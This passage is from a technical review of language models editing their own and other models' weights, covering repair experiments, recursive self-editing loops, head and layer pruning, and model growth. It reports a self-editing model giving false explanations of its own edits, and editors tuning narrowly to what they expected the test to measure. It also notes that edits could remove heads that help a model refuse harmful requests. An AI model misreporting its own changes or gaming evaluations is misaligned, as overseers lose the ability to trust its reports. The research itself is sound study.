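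The model found that the numbers in the residual stream grew enormously with depth and guessed that the earliest layers were the cause, but its edits there failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median one. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30 and no higher than 162.3 in any other output matrix. Clipping the layer-30 matrix, together with layer 0, at five times the median made more answers run out of tokens. A gentler clip, at fifteen times the median, worked. The model applied it to the layer-30 matrix and, as a precaution, to 19 output matrices in layers 0 to 10.

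On 200 held-out problems, this repair raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When Fan and colleagues clipped only the layer-30 matrix, the copy scored 55.0%. The model had correctly found the fault, but it also changed 19 healthy matrices, which lowered accuracy by 22 points. Its tests could hardly have revealed this, because it compared each edit with a copy that solved nothing, so any edit that included layer 30 would have looked like a success. To find the mistake, the model would have had to compare its edits with and without the extra clipping.

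The repair also worked on tasks the model had not used to find it. On six image benchmarks, the damaged copy scored 7.3% overall and the repaired copy 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy. On one of these benchmarks, which asks a model to click the right element of a screen, the damaged copy got 0 out of 100 correct, the repaired copy 89 and the undamaged model 93. This is good evidence that the edit removed the cause of the failure rather than only improving results on the mathematics problems.

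Fan and colleagues gave smaller models of the same family both tasks, with the same tools. The results at the shared limit of 16,384 tokens were:

| Model | Accuracy before any edit (%) | After editing its own weights (%) | Damaged copy after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 9.0 | no edit | no edit |
| 4B | 41.0 | edits withdrawn | 0.0 |
| 9B | 47.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 27B | 58.5 | edit withdrawn | 33.0 |

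The smaller models failed in different ways. Only about a tenth of the 2B model's attempts to run code on its own weights succeeded, and it never ran a test. The 4B model added random noise to its weights. In every paired test, the edited version solved nothing while the unedited one solved 40–50% of the problems. The model still kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model also added noise, but it tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so it couldn't detect a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that left it unable to solve any held-out problem.

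Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite itself emerges with scale. The repair task supports this, since only the 27B model succeeded under equal conditions. The evidence from self-improvement is weaker. At the shared limit, no model improved itself, and the 27B model did better than the 9B model because it withdrew a bad edit. The 27B model found its first useful edit under the shorter limit, but the smaller models were never run under that limit. Each entry in the table also comes from a single session, and the 27B model's results varied widely between sessions.

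The larger model was better at experimenting. The smaller models could compute edits and had the same function for removing a direction, but they didn't use the measurements to decide what to do next.

### Letting the edited model write the next edit

Zhang and Li built SELFWRITE, in which each merged model becomes the next editor, a step that Fan and colleagues left out. They ran it for five generations, starting with Qwen3.8-27B. They had set aside 500 problems from one large mathematics collection as a gate set, hidden from the editor, and another 500 as a held-out test set.

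The system accepted an edit from each of the first four generations. These edits added 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points on the gate set, raising accuracy from 73.95% to 76.45%. Zhang and Li write that every later generation produced a further improvement, but their results table shows no gain in the fifth.

The model answered each problem four times, so the gate score is based on 2,000 answers. The first edit added 24 correct answers and the third added only two. The system chose edits by their gate scores, so the held-out set is a fairer measure of progress. Accuracy on the held-out set rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in four rose from 82.60% to 84.80%, or 11 more problems.

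These gains are smaller than the best one in Fan and colleagues' experiment, but the experiments used different problems and different versions of Qwen. Qwen3.8-27B also started from a higher score, and a model that already answers three quarters of the problems correctly may have fewer failures that share a simple cause.

SELFWRITE shows that edits can accumulate without wrecking the model, which Fan and colleagues' design could not show. After four merges, the model could still run sessions and write working programs, and its total score had gone up.

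It is unclear whether the model became a better editor. The later gains were mostly smaller than the first, as one would expect if the easiest improvements came first. Later editors also had an advantage unrelated to their weights, because the system showed them the best earlier programs and let them search the results of all previous attempts. The 0.70-point gain in the fourth generation might therefore be due to better records. A direct test would give the original model the same records, have it write an edit for the third-generation weights, and compare that edit with the one the third-generation model wrote for itself.

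Zhang and Li also gave the editor ready-made functions for finding singular directions, comparing activations on right and wrong answers, and projecting a direction out of a matrix. In its prompt, they suggested combining the last two. The editor therefore didn't have to invent the method, though it still had to choose the layers, directions and strengths.

### How much the language model contributes

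In a three-day sprint, Goworek and colleagues repeated another of Takehi and colleagues' experiments, in which Astra writes all 20,486 weights of a small network in a single reply, without tools. The network plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs, compared with 517 in the original post. Astra also wrote networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that Goworek and colleagues had invented. These networks averaged 515, so Astra can't simply have been recalling a network from its training data.

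The networks are ordinary programs expressed as weights. The one in the original post has only 815 non-zero weights. A few units track the ball and predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to translate one of Astra's networks back into Python, and both resulting programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

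Astra did much worse when it had no program to translate. Goworek and colleagues asked it for a network that recognises handwritten digits, which is hard to do with explicit rules. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and training a network of the same shape gives 96.7%.

This result matters for self-editing because nobody can write out a large language model's skills as explicit rules. That may explain why the successful edits targeted something a short program can measure, such as a direction that separates finished from unfinished answers. Qwen3.8-27B, the model in Zhang and Li's experiment, is much weaker than Astra at writing networks from scratch. The best Breakout score from its networks in 96 runs was 41, while its Python strategies averaged 129. Its success in SELFWRITE probably depended heavily on the toolkit.

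Other critics dispute the claim that models read weights "natively". Goworek and colleagues relay Matthew Honnibal's point that every language-model experiment in the original post used Python, and that the Qwen repair also used forward passes. They add that most conditions were run only once. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that the ability probably emerged only because Astra had been trained on earlier experiments in which people had done the same.

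A model can make a useful edit without deeply understanding the weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image networks as plain text. The model did accurate local arithmetic, but when it had to say what the networks were for, it relied on familiar datasets. It said that networks trained on pictures of fast food had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures of animals and vehicles. Ahmed did not test editing, but warns that a model may find a helpful edit by search rather than by understanding. Fan and colleagues' 27B model fits this description fairly well. It used measurements to decide where to look, tried edits that mostly failed, and used tests to choose which one to keep.

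Yao (2026) argues in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* that a conventional program might also do this work if it is mainly measurement and search. Yao uses a fixed procedure that needs only forward passes and linear algebra. It first compares the largest weight in each matrix with the median weight, and the largest row size with the median row size. If a matrix stands out by more than a factor of four from what is typical across the network, the procedure clips it. It then checks for other problems, such as a direction that separates good answers from bad ones, or a change in the spread of the network's internal features. Each finding leads to a particular kind of edit, which the procedure keeps only if the results improve and the network retains its other abilities.

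In Fan and colleagues' damaged copy, the output matrix in layer 30 had a ratio of 1,397, more than eight times that of any other output matrix, so the first step of such a rule would probably have found the fault without running the model. The rule would also have left the 19 healthy matrices unchanged, because it clips only the matrix that stands out most.

Yao tested whether the procedure and a 27B language model with the same tools could choose the right kind of edit without being told the problem. The procedure was right 83.3% of the time and the language model 33.3%. These figures equal five sixths and two sixths, so the test may have contained few cases. Yao also calls the scripts in Fan and colleagues' experiment brittle because the model withdrew in five of eight sessions. That seems too harsh, since withdrawing left the model unharmed and the instructions were to withdraw when no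 edit clearly helped. However, those five sessions used computing time without producing anything.

Yao's procedure can also stop a model from looping. Many reasoning models end their thinking by producing a special marker, and the output layer contains a row of weights w that sets the marker's score. If h is the residual stream just before the output layer, the score is w·h. Yao replaces w with w + γd, where γ sets the strength and the direction d maximises

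(dᵀΔμ)² / (dᵀAd), subject to Qᵀd = 0

Here Δμ is the difference between the average h in repetitive passages and in normal ones, and A measures how much h varies within each kind of passage. The columns of Q span the average states of normal reasoning. A large numerator means d separates repetitive reasoning from normal reasoning, and a small denominator means it does so reliably. The constraint keeps the marker's score unchanged at those average normal states, so the edit should encourage the model to stop mainly when it is repeating itself.

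Yao computed such an edit from eight practice answers in mathematics and tested it on programming problems. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the edited DeepSeek-R1-0528-8B solved 84.2% of them, 14.6 percentage points more than with a standard method that cuts thinking short from outside. The result depended on the practice answers used, as edits from three of five sets passed Yao's acceptance check and those three averaged 75.4%. Fan and colleagues' model could not have found this edit because their rules forbid changes to the output layer.

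A fixed procedure can only make the kinds of edit that its designer has thought of. Yao's procedure includes an adjustment to the time-step bias of Gated DeltaNet layers, the same constant that Fan and colleagues' model shifted for its largest gain. Yao cites that experiment. Perhaps the two approaches will be used together, with a language model exploring unfamiliar faults and engineers turning what works into a routine that is more predictable and takes less compute.

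### Removing a fault and adding an ability

Yao also offers two mathematical results on what edits without training can achieve. The first concerns removing directions. Suppose that a fault adds something to the residual stream only along directions U, and that an editor removes those directions completely while putting back their average healthy value. This deletes the fault, but it also deletes any useful variation along U. Yao proves that the average increase in loss on healthy inputs is at most

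(L/2)·t + L·√(T·t)

where T is the total variance of the healthy residual stream, t is the part of it along U, and L limits how sharply the later layers can respond. If the healthy stream doesn't vary along U, then t = 0 and the removal costs nothing. If 1% of the variance lies along U, with T = 1 and t = 0.01, the limit is 0.105L.

This is an upper limit, so it can show that an edit is safe but not that it is harmful. Still, it suggests why Fan and colleagues' model did damage when it removed a direction from the late layers. Useful information in those layers may have shared that direction with the tendency to run on. Removing only 5% at layer 8 was far gentler.

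The second result limits what a linear layer can learn if everything before it stays fixed. Such a layer can only output weighted sums of the features it receives, plus a constant. Let Y be the outputs that the editor wants for a set of inputs, and let Π project onto everything that the layer can produce from its features. The smallest possible squared error is then

‖(I − Π)Y‖²

For example, suppose that a linear layer receives two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and should output their product. Over the four possible inputs, the product is uncorrelated with either number and averages zero, so the best linear layer outputs zero for every input.

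The same barrier applies to gradient descent if it trains only that layer. An editor can overcome this barrier by changing an earlier layer to produce the missing feature. In principle, edits without gradients can add abilities, but someone has to work out which features to build and where.

*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that edited the weights of much smaller networks, so these were not self-edits. One network was a transformer that had learned to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Its training data contained "jump" only on its own, and it failed on every longer command containing that word. Claude had the grammar of the commands and a few dozen examples. Its program moved the network's internal representation of "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added the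 action for "jump" to the output layer. Changing 257 weights raised accuracy on the longer commands from 0% to 99.8% and left the network's answers to the commands it had already learned unchanged.

Another network could walk to a named object in a simulated room but never picked one up. After an edit based on eight demonstrations, it picked up the object in 98.4% of trials. Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations reached at most 1.1% without harming the old skill. Both behaviours were new by any ordinary standard, but the edits relied on abilities the networks already had. The first could combine known commands, and the second could walk to the object.

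Li and colleagues' image experiments come closer to building something from scratch. To make a network more robust to noisy pictures, Claude's program measured how noise shifts the internal vectors, found MLP units that were almost idle on clean pictures, and rewrote two of them in each of three layers. The new units switch on when a vector moves in the direction typical of noise and subtract the shift. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, four programs gained 8.84 to 17.62 points, including any change in accuracy on clean pictures.

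Edits of this kind can also build on one another. Six further programs, written for a network that already had the noise correction, raised robustness to low contrast by 5.23 to 14.50 points and kept the earlier gain. Claude could see the first program's code, and each check also tested the previously installed abilities. SELFWRITE similarly shows later editors the earlier programs, but its gate set contains only mathematics problems.

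Many models can do a task when the prompt contains examples but fail without them. Making such an ability permanent falls between removing a fault and adding an ability. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, asked four frontier models to do this by editing the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The six tasks were simple, such as naming a country's capital or adding seven to a number. Before any edits, Qwen2.5-0.5B got almost nothing right without examples and averaged 89.3% with 16 examples in the prompt.

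Each editor received the same 16 examples and could run the model up to 50 times. In most of the runs that Skianis and Likas analysed, the editor measured how the examples shifted the residual stream and wrote that shift into the weights. It often did this with a few nearly inactive MLP units, which it set to activate when they detected the prompt's format. The edited models then did the tasks without examples. In finished runs, their average accuracy ranged from 88.5% to 93.0% across the four editors, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for fine-tuning on the same examples. With unfinished runs included, the average for Claude Opus 5.5 fell to 80.5%, below fine-tuning.

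The editors had an advantage here because they already knew the capitals and the French words and could add their own examples. When limited to the 16 examples, GPT-6 Astra averaged 81.0%, 5.5 to 7.2 points below the fine-tuned models. A model that edits itself has no editor that knows more than it does. It can store in its weights what it can already work out, but it would have to get new facts from somewhere else.

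The edits were also narrow, as the editors had mostly optimised for what they expected the test to measure. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the task as a question and answer, the accuracy of models edited by Claude Fable 5.1 fell to 13%, whereas putting examples in the prompt still gave 89%. In another version, they showed the editor four wordings and told it that the model would be tested on all of them. Average accuracy across the wordings rose from 32% to 78%, while accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%.

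In the most ambitious edits, Gemini 4 Argon was given only a one-sentence description of the task and a list of inputs, without answers. For doubling a number and for adding seven, it wrote small circuits that work digit by digit. These got every unseen number right, which the model had not managed even with examples in its prompt. Each circuit took about ten million weights. Skianis and Likas also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. It was 34 after one of these edits and 752,686 after the other, which left the model able to do the sum but unable to handle ordinary language.

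## Scaling, pruning and rewiring attention heads

Most of the edits so far changed MLPs or whole output matrices. An attention head is a smaller target, and an editor can single one out easily because a layer simply adds up what its heads write. Give each head a gate gᵢ, a number that multiplies its output:

a = x + Σᵢ gᵢOᵢhᵢ

In an unedited model, every gate is 1. A gate of 0 prunes the head, and any other value scales it. For example, −1 makes the head subtract what it used to add. Multiplying Oᵢ by the gate's value has the same effect.

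A mask is a set of gates kept apart from the weights. Qwen3.5-0.8B has six layers of ordinary attention with eight heads each, so its mask would be 48 numbers, and resetting them all to 1 restores the original model exactly. If an editor instead multiplies a gate of 0 into the head's output matrix Oᵢ, every entry becomes 0 and the old values can't be recovered from the matrix. Physical removal deletes the head's matrices from the file. Undoing either change requires a stored copy, which is small. One head's output matrix in this model has 262,144 entries and takes up about half a megabyte.

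Physically removing a head saves memory and computation, while a mask by itself saves neither. The saving can be smaller in many current models, where several heads share key and value matrices that an engineer can delete only when every head that uses them is gone.

### Rewiring a head

*Same Fix, Different Weights*, a 2026 replication of weight-space programming with Claude, describes a standard way of dividing a head into two circuits, one made of the query and key matrices and the other of the value and output matrices. An editor can change either circuit without changing the other. Replacing Qᵢ with Qᵢ(I − uuᵀ) stops the direction u at the current position from influencing where the head attends, without changing how it writes. Replacing Oᵢ with Oᵢ − uuᵀOᵢ stops the head from writing along u but leaves its attention unchanged. If Qᵢ is set to zero, the head gives equal weight to every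 position up to the current one and still writes the resulting average to the residual stream, so this does not prune it.

Rewiring one head can also disable another. The product QⱼOᵢ shows how strongly the queries of a later head j can respond to what head i writes, and an editor can compute it without running the model. Keys and values have similar products. Induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding what followed the same token earlier in the text, depend on such a connection. A head in an earlier layer has to record which token came before each position, and if an editor removes that head, the induction head can no longer find the token to copy.

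### Estimating a head's importance

The most direct test is ablation, which replaces a head's output with an uninformative value and measures how much worse the model gets. The value can be zero, the head's average output, or its output on an unrelated text. Zero is the right choice for an editor who intends to delete the head, because it reproduces the deletion. The other two are better for finding out what the head contributes, because they keep its output at a more normal size.

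Ablation needs a separate run for every head. Gradient scores are cheaper. If L is the model's loss, a straight-line approximation gives

L(gᵢ = 0) − L(gᵢ = 1) ≈ −∂L/∂gᵢ

and one backward pass gives this slope for every head at once. Michel, Levy and Neubig used the average size of the slope as an importance score in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). They found that they could remove many heads from trained translation models, and from the early language model BERT, with little loss.

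A third method trains the gates. Voita and colleagues (2019) gave each head a gate that could close completely, and added a training penalty that grew with the expected number of open gates. This favored keeping a head only if it improved the model enough to outweigh the penalty. In an English–Russian translation model, training closed 38 of the 48 encoder heads, and translation quality fell by only 0.15 points on the 0–100 BLEU scale.

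Weight-space programming forbids gradients, which rules out the last two methods, so a full survey of the heads takes many runs of the model. In the experiments in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra had 50 requests to run the model it was editing, and each request could compare one edited version with the original. Ablating each of the 48 heads once would have used 48 of the 50 requests.

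### Self-repair and redundant heads

Single-head ablation also has a systematic error. When a head disappears, later parts of the network often make up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this by comparing two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. The total effect is how far that score moves when the head is ablated and the rest of the network reacts. They define

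self-repair = Δscore − Δdirect effect

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An ablation test would measure the head's contribution as 0.2, less than half of its direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of ordinary text, and repeated the test on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. The repair was seldom complete, and it varied so much from token to token that the average is a poor predictor for any one token. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so its score for the correct token rose when the head was removed.

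Some of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from the normalisation step before the model scores the next token. This step divides the stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer whose output goes straight to this step,

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · Δdirect effect

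With a score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss.

But this kind of repair is partly an illusion, because the same division also raises the scores of wrong tokens. If the strongest rival had a score of 12 and the head didn't affect it, the correct token's lead shrinks from 3 to 2.55, a drop of nearly the full 0.5. Measuring the lead, or accuracy, is less misleading than measuring only the correct token's score.

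MLPs do some of the remaining repair. Certain neurons normally cancel part of the output of earlier components, and when an ablation removes that output, they cancel less. The neurons that do this differ from prompt to prompt.

A small example shows why this matters for pruning. Suppose that heads A and B both supply the same piece of information, and that a later component needs it only once. The model's success is then

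r = min(1, g_A + g_B)

With both heads present, r = 1. Removing either one leaves r at 1, so each looks useless when ablated separately, but removing both lowers r to 0. Gradient scores also fail, because at g_A = g_B = 1 the sum is well above the limit and a small change in either gate doesn't affect r. Learned gates do better. If the penalty is 0.1 for each open gate and 1 for failure, the total is 0.2 with both heads, 0.1 with one and 1 with neither, so training should settle on one.

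B can also be a pure backup that writes only what A has failed to write. While A works, B writes nothing, so neither measuring its direct effect nor ablating it reveals any use for it. Researchers first noticed self-repair in this form, in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. Rushing and Nanda measured one head at a time, so their results don't show how often removing heads together goes wrong, but they give good reason to expect that it does.

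Testing heads separately can also overstate the harm of removing them together. An induction head and the earlier head it depends on are each essential to copying a pattern, so adding up their ablation results counts the loss of that ability twice. With 48 heads there are 1,128 pairs, and far more groups of three or more, so an editor can't test every combination. It's more practical to remove heads one at a time, measure the rest again after each removal, and test the final combination.

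### A fixed rule for choosing heads

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) chose heads by examining their outputs. They studied three models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion weights, that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. These models sometimes reasoned too briefly and got easy problems wrong, whereas the problem in the Qwen models was endless repetition.

Sun and colleagues first collected answers to 1,000 school mathematics problems. In each layer they subtracted the average residual stream during long reasoning (over 1,000 tokens) from the average during short reasoning (under 100 tokens), and scaled the result to a unit vector u. Each head then got the score

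sᵢ = uᵀ · average(Oᵢhᵢ)

where the average covers the short reasoning. The 2% of heads with the highest scores, mostly in the middle layers, lost everything they wrote along u, through the projection edit Oᵢ − uuᵀOᵢ. This changed about 0.1% of the weights.

| Model | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K after (%) | Hardest MATH problems before (%) | Hardest MATH problems after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 90.80 | 93.50 | 90.25 | 91.15 |
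| 8B | 82.26 | 88.97 | 85.49 | 85.91 |
| 1.5B | 79.15 | 83.34 | 75.48 | 74.94 |

The gains on GSM8K are much larger than the variation between the ten runs used for each figure. The edit made little difference on hard problems. The average gain across five benchmarks and three models was 2.43 points, but almost half of that comes from one result, the 1.5B model's rise from 68.52% to 86.24% on elementary multiple-choice questions. Sun and colleagues found that the unedited model had sometimes answered those questions directly instead of choosing an option. The edit seems to have helped the model follow the multiple-choice format, which is useful but isn't an improvement in its mathematics.

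Scoring heads by what they write avoids the problem of self-repair because nothing is removed during the measurement. But the score uses only short reasoning, so a head that writes just as much along u during long reasoning would rank equally high, even though it could hardly explain why some answers are short. Comparing each head's average output in short and long reasoning would rule this out.

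ThinkEdit is a fixed procedure, and no language model took part in choosing these heads. Yao describes it as the earlier weight edit closest to his own method for controlling how long a model reasons.

### A network that gates its own heads

In *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues, 2025), the network selects which heads to use for each input, but only during training. Extra weights compute a relevance score for each head and MLP neuron. A mask keeps the k highest-scoring units in each group and sets the others to zero.

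A choice between on and off has no useful gradient, so training substitutes a smooth one on the backward pass. If x_k and x_{k+1} are the scores just inside and just outside the selection, unit i gets the weight

wᵢ = exp((xᵢ − γ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((xⱼ − γ)/T)

with γ halfway between those two scores and T the gap between them. For scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and k = 2, T is 1 and the weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The first two units are fully on during the forward pass, but all four receive a training signal. (The midpoint γ cancels out of the formula, so only the gap matters.)

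The network runs with and without the mask side by side, and training reduces the sum of the two errors. In one version, each layer selects its units using the information available at that point. In the other, a first pass through the whole network selects the units for a second pass.

Ferrao and colleagues wanted to make networks easier to interpret. They report that specific abilities became concentrated in fewer components, with little loss in the network's ability to predict text. Overall activity increased, so the gates did not train the network to work without its heads. The experiment used a network of 3.6 million weights trained on simple children's stories, and results at that size may not carry over to large models.

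After training, the gates are switched off, leaving an ordinary transformer with all its heads, so the method isn't self-modification in the strict sense. But it shows that a network can learn to use its own internal state to select heads, and a designer could presumably keep the gates on after training.

### Heads chosen by a language model

The clearest cases of a language model choosing individual heads come from Hu and colleagues' experiments, where Astra edited two smaller models. It ran one search for most of the tests, and eight of the resulting edits involved a head. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

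| Model and test | Edit | Before (%) | After (%) | Astra's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, GPQA Diamond (science) | Layer 15, head 6 removed | 25.25 | 29.67 | kept |
| 0.8B, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Layer 15, head 7 removed | 34.17 | 35.07 | discarded |
| 0.8B, IFEval (instructions) | Layer 15, head 7 reversed along one direction | 21.40 | 58.12 | kept |
| 0.8B, SciBench (science problems) | Three heads halved, one MLP unit reversed | 1.38 | 18.49 | kept |
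| 0.8B, SciCode (scientific programming) | Layer 23, head 5 removed, one MLP unit reversed and doubled | 0.00 | 0.00 | kept |
| 9B, GPQA Diamond | Layer 23, head 9 removed | 80.05 | 81.06 | discarded |
| 9B, SciCode | Layer 23, head 9 multiplied by 2.5 | 1.54 | 3.08 | kept |
| 9B, MedXpertQA (medicine) | Layer 19, head 11 made to respond less to one direction | 34.57 | 33.46 | discarded |

Only two of these gains are large, and one of them also involved an MLP unit. GPQA questions have four options, so the small model started at chance level and ended slightly above it. The 9B model's gain in programming came from solving one more task out of 65.

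The IFEval edit is the most interesting because Astra derived it from an ablation. It ran the model on one text with and without head 7 and recorded how the residual stream differed. It then took the part of the difference that was stronger late in the text than early on, and kept only what the head could write. With that direction as u, the edit was

O − 7uuᵀO

A strength of 7 reverses the head's output along u and makes it six times as large. The resulting score of 58.12% is close to the 62.3% that Takehi and colleagues reached on IFEval by editing two MLPs in the same model. Editing quite different components can apparently correct the same fault.

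The medical edit scales a head conditionally. Each head in these Qwen models has built-in gates that depend on the text. Astra changed the weights behind one head's gates so that they would close further when the stream resembled an unjustified change of answer. This raised accuracy on the practice questions by 6.8 points but didn't help on the real test.

An attention head's importance depends on the task. For example, Astra tried removing head 9 of layer 23 for science questions but amplified it for programming. Testing on only one subject can therefore lead a system to remove a head that matters for another, including heads that help a model refuse harmful requests.

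Some evidence suggests that Astra's choices weren't arbitrary. Its final edits to the small model changed only four of the 48 heads, and head 7 of layer 15 came up in three separate searches. That head also came up in a search on mathematics, where the unedited model solved 6 of 48 practice problems. Halving the head's output raised this to 9 and removing the head raised it to 8, differences too small to mean much. Changing what one MLP unit writes raised the score to 20. Removing the head as well added nothing, so Astra left the head out of the edit.

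However, choosing a head deliberately may work no better than finding one by random search. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) retested an earlier edit by Astra that zeroed 256 columns of layer 15's attention output matrix, the width of one head. The edit brought the small model to 22.0% on GSM8K and 13.8% on MATH-500, while the best of 352 random edits for each test reached 22.3% and 14.0%. The best of 352 is a demanding comparison, and most random edits did nothing or made the model worse.

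### Models choosing among their own heads

There is almost no evidence that a language model can deliberately select its own heads. The self-edits that Fan and colleagues describe in detail change whole output matrices or shift a constant in every Gated DeltaNet layer. Zhang and Li's example program also edits whole matrices.

The closest work is by Ling and colleagues, who had Qwen3.5-0.8B edit itself in a loop while a fixed program kept any edit that raised its score on practice questions. One successful edit changed only 16 numbers, which set how fast each head in the first layer forgets earlier text, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.0% to 24.2%. The model improved itself by changing constants that belong to individual heads, but it changed every head in that layer rather than choosing among them.

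The model mostly edited whichever weights came first in the catalogue, so it didn't really choose the layer either. When the catalogue was in layer order, 62% of the valid edits fell in the first layer. When it was shuffled, only 2.9% did, slightly less than that layer's share of the entries. All 15 of the best models from the ordered catalogue had changed these forgetting rates, and none of the nine from the shuffled one had.

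The model's stated reasons for its edits were no better. Its best GSM8K result from the original weights was a rise from 11.8% to 61.0%. The model wrote that the edit behind this result undid a multiplication by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied by that number again. Another explanation was just "The cost of one chair is $11", a sentence from one of its answers to a practice question.

A model with 800 million weights is weak evidence of what larger models could do, and Fan and colleagues' 27B model was much better at using measurements. Researchers could test this by asking a model of that size to name a few of its own heads and predict the effect of removing them, then removing them and comparing the results with those for randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

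## Adding, removing and repeating layers

A whole layer, like a single head, adds its output to the residual stream. If f(x) stands for everything that the layer's heads and MLP add together, the layer computes

y = x + f(x)

Deleting a layer removes its update, f(x), from the residual stream, and running it twice adds a second update. Whether the network still works depends on how far the change shifts the stream from what the later layers received in training.

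### Growing a network without changing its answers

If every head's output matrix Oᵢ and the MLP's output matrix M₂ are zero in a new layer, the heads and the MLP add nothing, so f(x) = 0 and the layer returns its input unchanged, whatever its other matrices contain. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026), a paper on enlarging image networks, uses this method. Engineers call such a change function-preserving, and they can make any number of these changes in a row without altering the network's answers.

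The new layer can still learn, because only its output matrices are zero. For example, an MLP with a single unit adds w₂φ(w₁x), where φ replaces negative numbers with 0. If x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0, the unit adds nothing. But φ(w₁x) is 6, so a small change to w₂ changes the output by six times as much, and gradient descent can start there. Changing w₁ has no effect until w₂ changes. If both weights start at zero, changing either one alone does nothing, and the unit never learns. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) rejects all-zero layers for this reason. In its tests, which grew networks from one layer or none, random and copied layers worked best, though neither kind preserves the function.

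The same idea can widen a layer. *Successive Capacity Growth* adds a head by copying the query, key and value matrices of an existing head and setting the new head's output weights to zero. A new MLP unit can also start with outgoing weights of zero, or it can be a copy of an existing unit, with the original's outgoing weights divided between the two so that a weight of 6 becomes 3 and 3. Net2Net (2016) used similar methods to start larger networks from smaller ones, and *Growing Transformers* (2025) traces the development from Net2Net to current methods that stack copies of a transformer's layers.

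Widening the residual stream takes more care. Suppose the normalisation layer divides a vector by its root mean square, and an engineer appends 64 zeros to a stream of 4,096 numbers. The mean square falls, so every normalised value grows by a factor of √(4160/4096), or about 0.8%. The engineer then has to divide the weights that multiply those values by the same factor.

For an editor that works without gradients, a new layer is an empty place to write in. It could hold the feature that the linear layer in the earlier example lacked, the product of two numbers x₁ and x₂ that are each 1 or −1. Leaving normalisation aside, an MLP computes this product with two units and a constant:

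x₁x₂ = φ(x₁ + x₂) + φ(−x₁ − x₂) − 1

If the signs match, one unit gives 2 and the result is 1. If they differ, both units give 0 and the result is −1. Language models that edit networks have had little need for new layers so far, because they could usually find nearly idle MLP units to overwrite.

Training new layers can worsen a model's performance on its original text, even if adding them didn't change its outputs. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, expanded a language model from 12 layers to 48, which increased its weights from 253 million to 857 million. Each new layer computed x + αB(x), with the gate α starting at 0, so the old and new models gave identical scores to every possible next token on a test batch. Lok then froze the original layers and trained only the new ones on other kinds of text. Perplexity on the original text rose from 28 to 481, although none of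 the original weights had changed.

Lok also counted the independent ways in which small weight changes could alter the model's output. At the start, only changes to the gates had any effect, so the 604 million new weights added only 36 independent directions, one for each new layer. All 36 were still independent after training. The model had therefore forgotten its old text while keeping its added capacity, which suggests that adding layers does not prevent forgetting.

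Developers often enlarge a model without preserving its function. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes duplicating layers 7 to 29 of a smaller model to reach 48 layers, then continuing training. Each copied layer adds its output a second time, so the enlarged model gives different answers from the start and needs further training to recover.

### Which layers can go

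Depth pruning deletes whole layers. A common way to choose them is Block Influence, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between a layer's input and its output, averaged over sample text. Engineers delete the layers with the lowest scores. If a layer's input is (1, 0) and the layer adds (0.1, 0.2), the score is 0.016, and if it adds (0, 1), the score is 0.29. A layer with a low score may still add information that later layers use, because the score measures only how much the layer changes the direction of its input.

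In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) pruned four language models this way, each with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept before any retraining.

| Model | Layers removed | Function calling (%) | Mathematics (%) | Structured output (%) | Instructions (%) | Knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 43 | 76 |
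| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 57 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5 | 6 | 21 | 33 | 87 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4 | 2 | 49 | 66 | 72 |

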